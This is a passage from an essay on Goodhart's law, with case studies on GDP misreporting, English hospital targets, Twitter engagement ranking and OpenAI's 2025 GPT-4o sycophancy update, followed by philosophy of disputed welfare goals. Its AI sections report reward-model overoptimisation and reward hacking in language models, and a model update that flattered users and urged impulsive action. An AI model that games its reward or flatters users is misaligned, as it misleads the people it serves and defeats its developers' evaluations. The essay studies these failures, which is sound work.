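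The least plausible assumption in these theorems is that errors are independent. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* pointed out that a smile is usually good evidence of happiness, but wouldn't be in a world with more smiling dolls than people. If an optimiser makes dolls to increase the number of smiles, the resulting error isn't random noise. The theorems therefore fit a funder who chooses from an existing list much better than they fit one whose choices change what goes on the list.

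AI developers have measured the effect under controlled conditions. They often train a language model to score highly on a reward model, which is itself trained on comparisons between answers to predict which ones people prefer. Gao and colleagues (2023) replaced the people with a fixed "gold" model so that they could observe both U and V. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the distance between the trained model and the original, then stalled or fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar set-up, training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and picking the best of up to 8,192 answers. The largest gain they could reach rose linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. In *Better Call Reward* (2026),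 a study of a model for legal reasoning, the proxy reward rose between training steps 15 and 45 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. Optimising does not always reduce true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality may improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too, though they doubt that the errors are independent of quality.

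### What reification adds

None of these mechanisms requires anyone to mistake the proxy for the goal. The head teacher who pays a bonus for test scores gets ten hours of drilling even if she knows that scores are not the same as learning. A person can also reify a score without rewarding anyone for it, and the score may then go on tracking its goal for years. Reification delays or prevents correction, because someone who mistakes the proxy for the goal has no reason to look for a gap between them.

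Suppose the teacher shifts gradually from 5 and 5 to 7 and 3 in the first year, 9 and 1 in the second, and 10 and 0 in the third. In the first year, scores rise by 40% and the benefit to pupils falls by about 8%. That loss is small and easy to reverse, but only someone who looks at the pupils' untested work will find it. In the second year the benefit falls by another third, and in the third it disappears. A head who believes the score is the amount the pupils have learned sees three years of progress and may decide to increase the bonus.

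Management researchers call this confusion surrogation. Manheim, citing work by Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), describes managers who forget that measures are imperfect proxies and "improperly reify the measures as identical to their goals". He thinks it is especially common where the goals were vague, because a precise number easily takes their place.

Reification also affects how people respond to evidence they did not look for. If employers complain that the school's leavers cannot write a letter, a head who regards the test score as a proxy for learning has learned something about the score, while one who equates the score with learning will conclude that the employers are mistaken or that the leavers have become lazy since the test. Operationalism, which defines a concept by the procedure for measuring it, similarly protects a proxy from contrary evidence. Campbell recounts that contractors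 whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the pupils the answers, then argued that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal.

Even the mildest form of the law does more harm when a funder mistakes the score for the benefit. Because half of a top score is luck, the funder should expect a benefit of 1.5 from the programme that scored 3. A funder who instead promises 3 will probably blame the people who ran the programme, unfairly, when it delivers 1.5. In the example of the clerical slips, the top score keeps rising as the search gets longer, so a funder who looks only at scores always has a reason to extend the search. Checking what the chosen programmes deliver as well can reveal that searching a thousand works less well than searching a hundred.

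Recognising that a measure is only a proxy does not make it match the goal. V may be hard to observe, and the people who notice the problem may not be the ones who set the bonus. Researchers who can observe both the proxy and V have some evidence that checking one against the other helps. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits against the true reward reduce the part of a language model's proxy score that true quality does not support. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers can also slow the decline by repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human judgements, though each round helps less than the one before.

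## What happened when proxies for welfare were optimised

In a model of Goodhart's law, the modeller defines both the proxy and the goal, so anyone can compare them. In real institutions, researchers can compare them only if they have separate evidence about the goal, preferably from people who gain nothing by raising the proxy. They have such evidence in the four cases below, though it is much weaker for AI assistants than for hospitals.

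| Proxy | Good it stood for | Who gained when it rose |
|---|---|---|
| Reported GDP growth | Actual growth, and through it living standards | Governments, and local officials with growth targets |
| Waiting times in English hospitals and ambulance services | Prompt and effective care | Managers, who could lose their jobs over bad figures |
| Engagement with posts on Twitter | Posts that users value | The company, because users stayed longer |
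| Users' approval of an AI assistant's answers | Answers that help people | The company, which wanted a model that users liked |

### Growth figures and night-time lights

Towns and roads usually get brighter as an economy grows, and a government can't easily fake the light that satellites record. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used this to check official growth figures for 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, comparing how much reported GDP rose for a given increase in light in democracies and autocracies. To take invented figures, 10% more light might go with 3% more reported GDP in democracies and 4% more in autocracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. After twenty years at those rates, the economy would have grown by 49%, but its officially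 reported growth would be 70%.

Martinez still found the gap after allowing for many differences between economies that could lead autocracies to produce more output for the same light. The gap was also wider where governments had stronger reasons to exaggerate or faced weaker checks, which is hard to explain by differences in how economies use light.

But lights are also only a proxy. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) found that local income or output rises roughly in proportion to light in Italy and the United States, but that in Indonesia the relationship depends on the size of the areas compared. Some of the gap between autocracies and democracies could therefore come from geography. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) reports that democracies also overstate growth, and that an overstatement of about 1% precedes a rise of about 0.5% in support for the government.

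China's National Bureau of Statistics compiles national GDP from data collected by local governments, which gain by meeting growth and investment targets. According to *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the bureau has adjusted the local figures by an average of about 5% of GDP since the mid-2000s. The paper argues that these corrections became too small after 2008, and estimates that growth between 2008 and 2016 was 1.7 percentage points below the official rate. But *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2018) uses night-time lights to weight various Chinese indicators, and its results are consistent with growth above the official rate. The size of any national error is therefore still in dispute, but the local overstatement is better established because the bureau itself corrects for it.

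The mechanism here is adversarial, because officials raise the figure without changing the economy. The targets give them a reason to falsify, so Goodhart's law operates here through fraud, which is often offered as an alternative to it. Those who falsify cannot be sincerely confused, since they must know that the figure and the economy differ.

China's statistics bureau recognises that local governments overstate output but has no power to stop them, according to NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Communist Party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "for reference only". He preferred to look at electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank lending, according to a leaked cable described in Voice of America's *Top Chinese Official Quoted Calling Economic Data 'Man-Made'*.

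### Waiting times in England

From 2001 the Department of Health gave each health service organisation in England an annual star rating, which combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score. Managers with poor results risked dismissal and public shaming. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning.

Reported performance improved greatly. The share of patients spending more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and by 2003 the worst reached nearly 70%. In March 2003, almost no patients waiting for a planned hospital admission in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.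 All three had similar health services to England's but no star ratings.

In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Some of this gap may be due to honest error, since patients can misjudge how long they waited and many hospitals were using record systems older than the target.

Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In honest records, the number of calls should vary fairly smoothly around the eight-minute limit, but some records showed a spike at eight minutes. This suggests that staff had recorded responses of between eight and nine minutes as under eight. Services also differed widely in what they counted as life-threatening, from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%.

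Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets. Some kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The hospital could cause this harm without falsifying records, by moving effort from an unmeasured task to a measured one, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

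The criticism that the government simply chose bad proxies is fair for the overall rating, since a hospital could earn three stars while running a scandalously poor clinical service, and researchers found no relationship between stars and the quality of adult critical care. It is less fair for waiting times, which patients care about and which can affect their health.

The staff who altered records did so knowingly, but it is less clear what ministers knew. No one systematically audited the data, and Bevan and Hood suspect that the government preferred not to look. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, the prime minister, that a target for doctors to see patients within 48 hours had led many practices to refuse bookings any further ahead. Blair was apparently surprised. He may not have known about the gaming, but that doesn't mean he believed that a good figure was the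 same thing as good care.

### A target that saved lives

In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) later answered the narrower question of whether the four-hour target in emergency departments made patients more or less likely to die.

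The target covered every English public hospital at once, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it began, so there was no untreated group to compare. Gruber and colleagues relied instead on the large number of patients who left just before the four-hour limit. They assumed the target made no difference to patients who left within three hours or after about six hours and forty minutes. They used those patients' waits to estimate what the waits in between would have been without a target, and then did the same for admissions, costs and deaths.

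| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Wait, for patients affected | 21 minutes shorter |
| Chance of admission to hospital | 12% higher |
| Inpatient costs within 30 days | 5% higher |
| Deaths within 30 days | 14% lower |
| Deaths within a year | 3% lower |

The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* estimates that the target reduced one-year mortality from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone. The cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) was close to what the NHS routinely pays.

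Hospitals gamed this target too. The additional patients they admitted did not receive significantly more inpatient treatment, so many were probably admitted only to meet the waiting-time target. This raises the possibility that the admissions, rather than the shorter waits, saved lives.

Gruber and colleagues separated these effects with two comparisons. The target cut waits by more for patients with more serious diagnoses, but it did not raise their admissions by more than other patients'. Their mortality fell the most. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions than usual, but its effects on waits and mortality hardly changed. Both results suggest that faster treatment, rather than extra admissions, saved the lives.

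The estimate depends on the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried through were otherwise like those who still waited more than four hours. The two groups were similar in age and in the share who came by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the target look less beneficial than it was. Hospitals might also have slowed the care of people who would have left within three hours, but several checks showed no sign of this. The evidence is therefore strong, though indirect. It does not cover harm outside the emergency department, such as the harm to the eye patients.

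Bevan and Hood cited a peak in emergency waits at four hours as evidence of gaming, and Gruber and colleagues used the same peak to show that the target saved lives. A cluster of results at a target shows that people are responding to it. Researchers need a separate measure, such as deaths, to find out whether the response helps anyone.

### Posts people react to and posts they want

In 2023 Twitter chose which posts to show by predicting ten kinds of engagement with each one, such as replying to it or spending two minutes on it. If people engage with what they want to see, this method gives them what they want. The company had found in experiments that people spent more time on the site when it ranked posts this way than when it showed the newest first.

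For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American users in February 2023: the first ten the ranking system would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The users rated both sets in a mixed order. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. On a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would move an average post to about the 68th percentile.

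| What users reported | Ranked posts compared with recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the posts the ranking system chose, which made them a little happier as well as angrier. The proxy failed for political posts, where it selected angrier posts that users valued less. The system was probably selecting posts whose value the proxy overstated. If anger draws replies whether or not readers value the post, ranking by replies will favour angry posts.

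People may see angry posts because they follow angry accounts, but the comparison with recent posts from the same accounts makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. Engagement may also have always been a bad proxy for what people value in politics. Milli and colleagues found a gap between engagement and what users say they want, but they observed the two sets of posts at one point in time, so they could not tell whether ranking by engagement had widened the gap. Ranking might have widened it if people had learned to write angrier posts. However, experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months.

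What users say they want is also an imperfect measure. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's posts by that person's own answers, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because posts from the other political side, and attacks on the reader's own side, had dropped out. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts avoided most of the problem. The re-ranking had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so it is weak evidence of what a whole platform would look like.

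The study did not examine what Twitter's managers believed. They may have wanted only to keep people on the site, in which case engagement was close to their goal and they had not mistaken it for something else. If they thought engagement showed what people valued, they had mistaken a proxy for the good itself. They could have built the same ranking system in either case.

### Training an assistant on approval

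On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Four days later the company began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with an update that added a new reward signal to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something is wrong with an answer. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

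Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That trial drew partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the training, so it was likely to share the same bias. Regnault had similarly worried that his air thermometers could agree with one another and all be wrong. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

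This gap is the least well measured of the four. OpenAI gives no figure for how much more the new model flattered people or how many it harmed, and the account comes from the company responsible. It is also unclear how much the approval data contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI thinks each change may have played a part. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. That would mean OpenAI chose a bad proxy, whereas on OpenAI's account the proxy was useful and did harm only when other changes left too little to restrain it.

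### Gaming and sincere confusion

Sincere confusion is harder to identify than fraud, because someone who believes the figure and someone who would rather not know the truth both fail to check it. Bevan and Hood point out that when a hospital reports that it has met its targets, ministers cannot tell which of four situations they are in:

- the hospital is doing well in every respect;
- it has met the targets at the expense of care that nobody measures;
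- it has met the letter of the targets and defeated their purpose;
- it has missed the targets and hidden the fact.

Without an audit, a sincere minister and a cynical one receive the same report and can give the same speech about it.

OpenAI's decision comes closest to confusing the proxy with the good, but the company described its standard evaluations as "a proxy for how useful our model is", and staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time. They knew in general that approval and usefulness could differ, yet when evidence of the two conflicted, they still based the decision on approval. None of the four cases contains clear evidence that the people in charge literally mistook the proxy for the good, so the failures can be explained without reification. Reification may have been more common among people who saw only the published figures, such as voters reading about growth or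 patients choosing a three-star hospital.

The remedy depends on whether a manager sincerely believed the waiting figures or altered them. Seeing the survey results gives a manager who believed the figures a reason to investigate. A manager who altered them learns nothing new from the survey, and will stop only if the rewards change or someone is likely to notice.

### Why the four-hour target helped

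How people could meet each target explains which targets did good better than the strength of the incentive does. The same government, with the same threats to managers, produced both the emergency target that saved lives and the outpatient target that led to patients losing their sight. An emergency department can meet the four-hour limit by treating people sooner, which itself benefits seriously ill patients, so even a manager who cared only about meeting the target had a reason to do something useful. But rewriting an ambulance's response time doesn't get it to the patient any sooner, and inflating a growth figure doesn't produce any more goods.

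A target can also harm the patients it leaves out. New and returning eye patients needed the same appointments, so a target for one group reduced care for the other. In the emergency department, the staff's concern for patients probably limited the damage. Gruber and colleagues argue that hospitals care about mortality, and that doctors will treat someone with a knife wound immediately whatever the target. This makes them unlike the teacher in the model who does not care how well the pupils learn.

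Bevan and Hood would keep targets but make them harder to game. They recommend proper audits of the data, more in-person visits, and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors will measure and when, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on.

### What four cases can support

The four cases were chosen because researchers had found something interesting in them, so they cannot show how often optimised proxies fail. Failures that cause a scandal attract investigators, while targets that work may not, which could make failure look more common than it is. It could also look less common than it is, because some failures go unnoticed when nobody has a second measure to compare with the first.

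The cases show that several of the mechanisms in the theory operate in real institutions. The four-hour target is also a counterexample to the popular version of Goodhart's law, because hospitals had strong incentives to meet it and visibly distorted some decisions to do so, but still saved lives. Comparisons within the cases are more informative than the number of cases. Researchers can compare England with Scotland, and ranked posts with recent ones, but OpenAI has published no comparable figures for its two models. To estimate how often targets do more harm than good, researchers would have to list targets when governments and companies introduce them, before anyone knows the results, and then track the goal behind every target using a measure that the people under pressure do not control.

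## Optimising a measure when the goal itself is disputed

People can agree that the English hospital failed the eye patients who lost their sight without agreeing about what makes a life go well. A government that sets out to raise life satisfaction is harder to judge. Suppose its citizens end up more satisfied and more cheerful but get less of what they want. A hedonist may call the policy a success and a desire theorist may call it a failure, even if both accept every figure.

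### The argument from disputed goals

Written out in steps, the difficulty is this:

1. To say that a proxy has failed is to compare it with a goal.
2. People who agree on all the facts about a policy can still disagree about what welfare is, and there may be no fact that makes one of them right.
3. When welfare is the goal, the comparison therefore has no agreed second term.
4. An institution that optimises the proxy still has to choose between policies, and it chooses as if the goal were whatever the proxy rewards.
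5. It therefore settles the dispute in practice, without anyone having argued for the result.

Someone who thinks there is a true theory of welfare can accept this whole argument. If hedonism is true, the hedonist's comparison is correct, and the third step amounts only to the claim that other people reject it. That step also applies only where the theories lead to different conclusions, which they seldom do in a case such as a patient going blind.

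A target applies one view of welfare to every case, and its users can mistake that view for a finding. A minister who ignores the numbers and uses her own judgement also acts on some view of welfare, but her colleagues can see that she has made a judgement and ask for her reasons, and she may decide the next case differently. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, point out that analysts make a value judgement as soon as they write down an objective function, the quantity they intend to maximise. They also warn against justifying a decision on the grounds that it is optimal, since an optimiser can serve a narrow interest as efficiently as a good one.

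The philosopher Nguyen, in *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from his 2026 book *The Score*, compares passing off value judgements as objective to money laundering. One method is to hide a value judgement behind correct arithmetic, as a 1948 cost-benefit analysis for the US National Park Service did when it valued a day's visit at 12.5 cents. Another is to replace a loose concept with something easy to measure. A student told Nguyen that health was objective because anyone can measure weight loss. The scales may be accurate, but somebody still had to decide that losing weight counts as getting healthier. Life satisfaction targets use this second method. Statisticians can check the survey average, but their checks can't show that it should stand for welfare.

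Optimising a measure can also end a dispute about the goal by changing what people experience. Professional tasters score wine out of 100 without food, because the scores would vary too much with the dish. High scores sell wine, so many producers now make strongly flavoured "fruit bombs" that do well in tastings but interact little with food. Nguyen suggests that people who grow up with these wines may never learn what they are missing. Henderson, in *Score-Keeping and Convergence*, quotes a similar passage from *The Score* about skateboarding, where professional tournaments shifted attention from grace to height and the number of spins. Nguyen concludes that scoring systems "don't just discover a convergence that was already there". He does not measure how much either activity changed, but if people agree because a score has removed the alternatives, their agreement is not evidence that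 the score was right.

### What failure can mean

A proxy can stand in three different relations to a goal, and the word "failure" means something different in each.

| Situation | Example | What "failure" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| One definite goal that nobody has measured | Survival of emergency patients | The goal did worse than it would have done otherwise, whether or not anyone knows |
| Several defensible goals | Welfare | The policy did badly by a particular view, or by all of them |
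| No goal beyond the measure | Points in a board game | Somebody miscounted |

Better evidence can settle an argument about whether a policy failed when the policy has one definite goal, as the figures on deaths did for the four-hour target. If several goals are defensible, better evidence shows how the policy did by each, but people may still disagree about the overall verdict. Someone who says without qualification that the policy failed is either relying on one view of the goal or claiming that it failed on every defensible view.

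Cases with no goal beyond the measure are rarer than they look. Even in a board game, where players do not ask whether the points track some further quantity, they can complain that the scoring makes the game boring. They are then judging the points by how much they enjoy playing, which is a goal beyond the measure. An operationalist might define welfare as the score on a national index, so that any rise in the score is a success by definition. A government that adopted the index to improve people's lives cannot use this defence, because it already had that goal.

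People also disagree about what kind of problem they face in measuring welfare. A convinced hedonist thinks welfare is one definite goal that is hard to measure. Someone unsure which theory is true has several candidates and hopes that further argument will eliminate some. A third person may think that no fact favours one candidate over another, and expects to have to choose one rather than discover which is right. An official who reifies a life satisfaction score treats it as welfare itself and doesn't notice that the goal is disputed.

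### Policies P and Q

Suppose a ministry can afford only one of two policies, and that all the scores below run from 0 to 10 and are accurate.

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, the proxy | 10 | 7 |
| Pleasure | 9 | 7 |
| Satisfied preferences | 2 | 7 |
| Objective list | 3 | 6 |
| Average of the last three | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Lowest of the last three | 2 | 6 |

The proxy selects P. Hedonists call this a success because P also gives people more pleasure. Desire theorists and objective list theorists call it a failure. Neither group has found an error in the survey, and a more accurate survey would still select P.

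Using life satisfaction as a proxy to choose between policies makes sense if welfare is life satisfaction, or if life satisfaction ranks the policies in the same order as the true theory of welfare does. A ministry can act on either assumption without stating it.

Q has the higher average across the three theories, at 6.7 to P's 4.7. Averaging in this way assumes that each theory deserves equal weight and that a point on one scale matters as much as a point on another. P overtakes Q if the ministry gives hedonism more than two thirds of the weight and splits the rest evenly between the other two theories. P also overtakes Q if the weights stay equal but a point of pleasure is worth more than four points on either of the other scales. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the final average whether the ministry is confident that hedonism is true or thinks that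 a point of pleasure is worth more.

The third rule ranks policies by their lowest score under any theory, and it also favours Q, by 6 to 2. It needs no weights, but it still compares levels across theories, and a single theory can decide the result. If someone adds an ascetic theory on which comfort is bad for people, and P scores 2 on it and Q scores 1, then P wins by 2 to 1, even if hardly anybody believes the new theory. The ministry therefore has to decide which theories are defensible before it can use this rule.

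Laufer and colleagues describe a common compromise, in which analysts maximise one quantity but require some minimum standard. If the ministry maximises life satisfaction among policies that score at least 5 on every theory, it chooses Q, but if it lowers the minimum to 2, it chooses P. The ministry now has to choose a minimum instead of a goal, and that is just as much a value judgement.

A third policy that scored 8 on all four rows would be better than Q on every view, so the ministry could prefer it to Q without settling the dispute. Many real choices may be like this, since people who are healthy and get what they want are often happier too. But when policies compete for the same money, a policy can get an extreme score on life satisfaction by sacrificing whatever the survey answers barely reflect. The more policies the ministry compares in search of the highest score, the more likely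 it may be to choose one like P.

### A wellbeing index with the wrong weights

Economists have made a similar argument about national wellbeing statistics. Benjamin, Cooper et al. (2019) wrote *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* in reply to colleagues who want governments to make wellbeing their goal. They drafted a passage on Goodhart's law that the final version left out, and one of them later posted it in Supply Side Liberal's *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*.

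Even if a single question about life satisfaction is a good proxy for overall wellbeing today, it will stop being one once a government aims at it if people's answers give some parts of wellbeing too little weight. A government that maximises the score on a limited budget will in effect search for whatever raises satisfaction relative to everything else. If the answers give too little weight to the future or to people abroad, for example, even a well-meaning government may spend too little on education or foreign aid. To be sure that the target cannot backfire, one would have to know that the score can never rise while overall wellbeing falls.

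They have some evidence that the weights are wrong. In a survey of 561 students from 23 American medical schools, they used each student's ranking of hospitals to estimate how much of one feature, such as prestige, the student would give up for another. They then made the same estimate from the students' predictions of their own happiness or satisfaction. The two estimates typically differed by 60% or more.

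Benjamin and colleagues would replace the single question with many questions, covering health, family, sense of purpose and so on, and weight the answers by what each respondent would trade for what:

index = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …

Here w₁ is the person's level of the first aspect of wellbeing, and m₁ is how much they value one more point of it. Benjamin and colleagues say that the index tracks preferences only approximately, and only for small changes. This matters if a government optimises it. Suppose someone has 5 points each of health and income, and the square root of their product represents the person's preferences. At 5 and 5 an extra point of either is worth the same, so each gets a weight of one half. Now suppose the government can trade each point of health for 1.2 points of income. Trading 0.4 points of health helps slightly, raising the square root from 5 to 5.02. But the index keeps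 rising until no health is left, by which point it has gone from 5 to 5.5 and the square root has fallen to 0. The weights were correct at the start, but the government would have had to keep asking people for new ones as health and income changed.

The argument about weights is sound if the goal is what people prefer. Benjamin and colleagues define wellbeing as what people would choose for themselves if they were fully informed, clear-headed and unbiased, a standard they describe as "widely, albeit not universally, accepted" in moral philosophy. This definition replaces a dispute between several goals with a single goal that is hard to observe. A hedonist could use the same reasoning against their index. If people want status more than they enjoy it, an index weighted by preferences gives status too much weight, and a government that maximises the index will produce too little pleasure.

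The conclusion a reader draws from a measure can depend heavily on the goal they have in mind. Women's reported happiness in the United States declined between 1972 and 2006, although many objective measures of their lives improved. Benjamin and colleagues, who cite this finding, are confident that women are now better off, and therefore doubt that happiness reports capture the whole of wellbeing. They also allow for other explanations, such as that people now expect more of women. Someone who equates welfare with happiness might accept the reports and conclude that women's welfare fell.

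### Goals that a proxy understates

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asks why anyone expects optimising a proxy to do harm. It is trivially true that maximising a proxy U usually achieves less of a goal V than maximising V itself. It is a further claim that V will eventually fall. For any V that the proxy overstates, one can define another goal,

V′ = 2U − V

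that the proxy understates by the same amount.

| Proxy U | Goal V | Goal V′ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 16 | 24 |
| 30 | 12 | 48 |

In the first row, which represents ordinary conditions, the proxy U matches both goals. As U rises further, V rises more slowly and then declines, while V′ rises faster than U, eventually more than twice as fast. Observations under ordinary conditions fit both goals equally well, so anyone who expects harm must know something more about the goal.

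Readers of the post objected that V′ is artificial. If U is GDP and V is human flourishing, V′ is "twice GDP minus human flourishing", which nobody wants. V′ also contains U, so naturally the two rise together. Another reader compared Armstrong to a marksman who paints the bullseye after firing. A third pointed out that a powerful optimiser tends to leave the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated.

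These replies are a reason for caution about a proxy chosen only because it correlated with the goal in the past. They do not show that the goal will end up worse than it began, because a goal that loses its connection with the proxy might return to its average. Not all goals of the second kind are artificial, either. A planner who wants the highest total welfare might use the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. If that person's welfare rises without limit, everyone else's must be at least as high, so total welfare also rises without limit.

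Majka and El-Mhamdi give a mathematical example of how much the relation between goal and error matters. In one of their models, the goal averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and the errors are heavy-tailed, with the largest tending to occur where the goal is smallest. With one choice of settings, cases with a proxy score above 20 have an expected goal value of only about 0.0025. If the same errors were independent of the goal, that expected value would stay close to 1. Someone who sees only the proxy scores cannot tell which result to expect.

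Armstrong thinks something about human values probably does justify expecting harm. For instance, they may depend on several things at once, so that losing one spoils the rest. This is plausible to someone who thinks a good life needs health, friendship and freedom together, but less so to a simple hedonist, who recognises only one good. People who disagree about welfare can therefore disagree about how dangerous it is to optimise a proxy for it.

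The marksman comparison assumes that people fix the goal before they choose the proxy. When the goal is in dispute, a ministry can choose the goal afterwards. A ministry that chose P because it scored 10 on life satisfaction can later point to its 9 for pleasure and say that pleasure was the aim all along.

### Value capture

A ministry that does this still has a goal it could state. But metrics can also replace the goal in people's own thinking, which Nguyen (2024) regards as a separate problem in *Value Capture*. He says value capture begins with a person or group whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often a number. Capture happens when that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their decisions in some part of life.

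Nguyen's first example is a couple who went on a long European holiday with one of his relatives. The couple wore Fitbits, which count steps, and would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps. They cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's total. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

People can use a measure without value capture. Someone might use a step counter for a few months, ask whether they feel better, and change the target or stop if they don't. They are still judging the target by their fuller idea of health. Similarly, an applicant who consults law school rankings to find a school that will help her campaign for immigration reform is not captured as long as she will accept a slightly lower-ranked school for better training. But people may be captured even if they keep describing their values in the old way. An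 academic can say that she cares about truth while judging each of her articles by how often others cite it.

A captured person, like someone who reifies a score, has no reason to look for a gap between the metric and the goal. People can be captured even without a reward. The United Nations ranks countries by its Human Development Index, which it published with a long report explaining how much the ranking oversimplifies quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, readers largely ignored the report, and governments became very eager to climb the ranking even though doing so brought no concrete reward.

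Nguyen does not expect better metrics to solve the problem. Large institutions need numbers that strangers can apply in the same way, and such numbers leave out what varies from one person or place to another. In medieval England, for example, a hide was the amount of land that would support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. The hide measured something closer to what a family needed than the acre did, but only people who knew the local land could apply it. A distant official could use the acre, which is the same size everywhere.

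People who adopt such a number as a value lose the chance to adjust it to suit themselves. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to climb ever harder routes, as beginners usually do, and was miserable. He began to look for elegant routes and climb them with control instead, and he came home happy. The philosopher Elijah Millgram holds that people learn which goals suit them by living with a goal and noticing whether they are interested or bored. Someone who takes a standard metric as given cannot use that feedback to improve it.

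This is a good account of what a climber loses by sticking to a standard that makes him miserable. It is less clear what is wrong when capture makes people content. Nguyen accepts that a captured person can be wholehearted and full of energy. A hedonist might say such a person has lost nothing, while an objective list theorist might count the loss of the operas and the friendships as a harm. Nguyen talks of flourishing, and offers an emotionally richer and more engaged life as a less mysterious substitute. His case against capture therefore also depends on a view of welfare that some people reject.

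### When a clear metric is a reasonable choice

Many people buy step counters because they know they intend to exercise but don't, and a score motivates them to do what they had already decided to do. Nguyen accepts that capture can be voluntary and sometimes worthwhile. He objects that people who consent to it must accept the whole package unchanged, as they do when they click "accept" on a software licence.

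Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, goes further and argues that an oversimplified value can be good for someone because it is oversimplified. His example is a woman at high risk of alcoholism. Ideally she would drink occasionally and in moderation. But each drink can seem worth having on its own, and the habit could ruin her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drink is worth 1 to her on the day she has it, but makes every day of the year worse by 0.01. Whatever she does on other days, she gains 0.99 today by drinking. If she reasons like this every day, she gains 1 and loses 3.65 each day.

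An app that counts a recovering alcoholic's sober days may lead her to believe that a drink is never worth the risk. Ridge says that this value is wrong in the sense that it is false, but right in the sense that her life goes better if she holds it. He thinks Nguyen moves too quickly from saying that a value is false to saying that it is bad for the person who holds it.

The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't follow that she needs the false belief. She could believe that an occasional drink would be fine if she could stop there, know that she probably can't, and adopt a firm rule for that reason. If she reviews the rule once a year, while sober, she can still check it against her fuller values, and Nguyen would not call it capture. Ridge replies that people find such rules very hard to keep when they can see the case for an exception. He also admits that absolute beliefs can backfire.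 Some evidence suggests that people who think one drink makes them an alcoholic are more likely to binge after a lapse.

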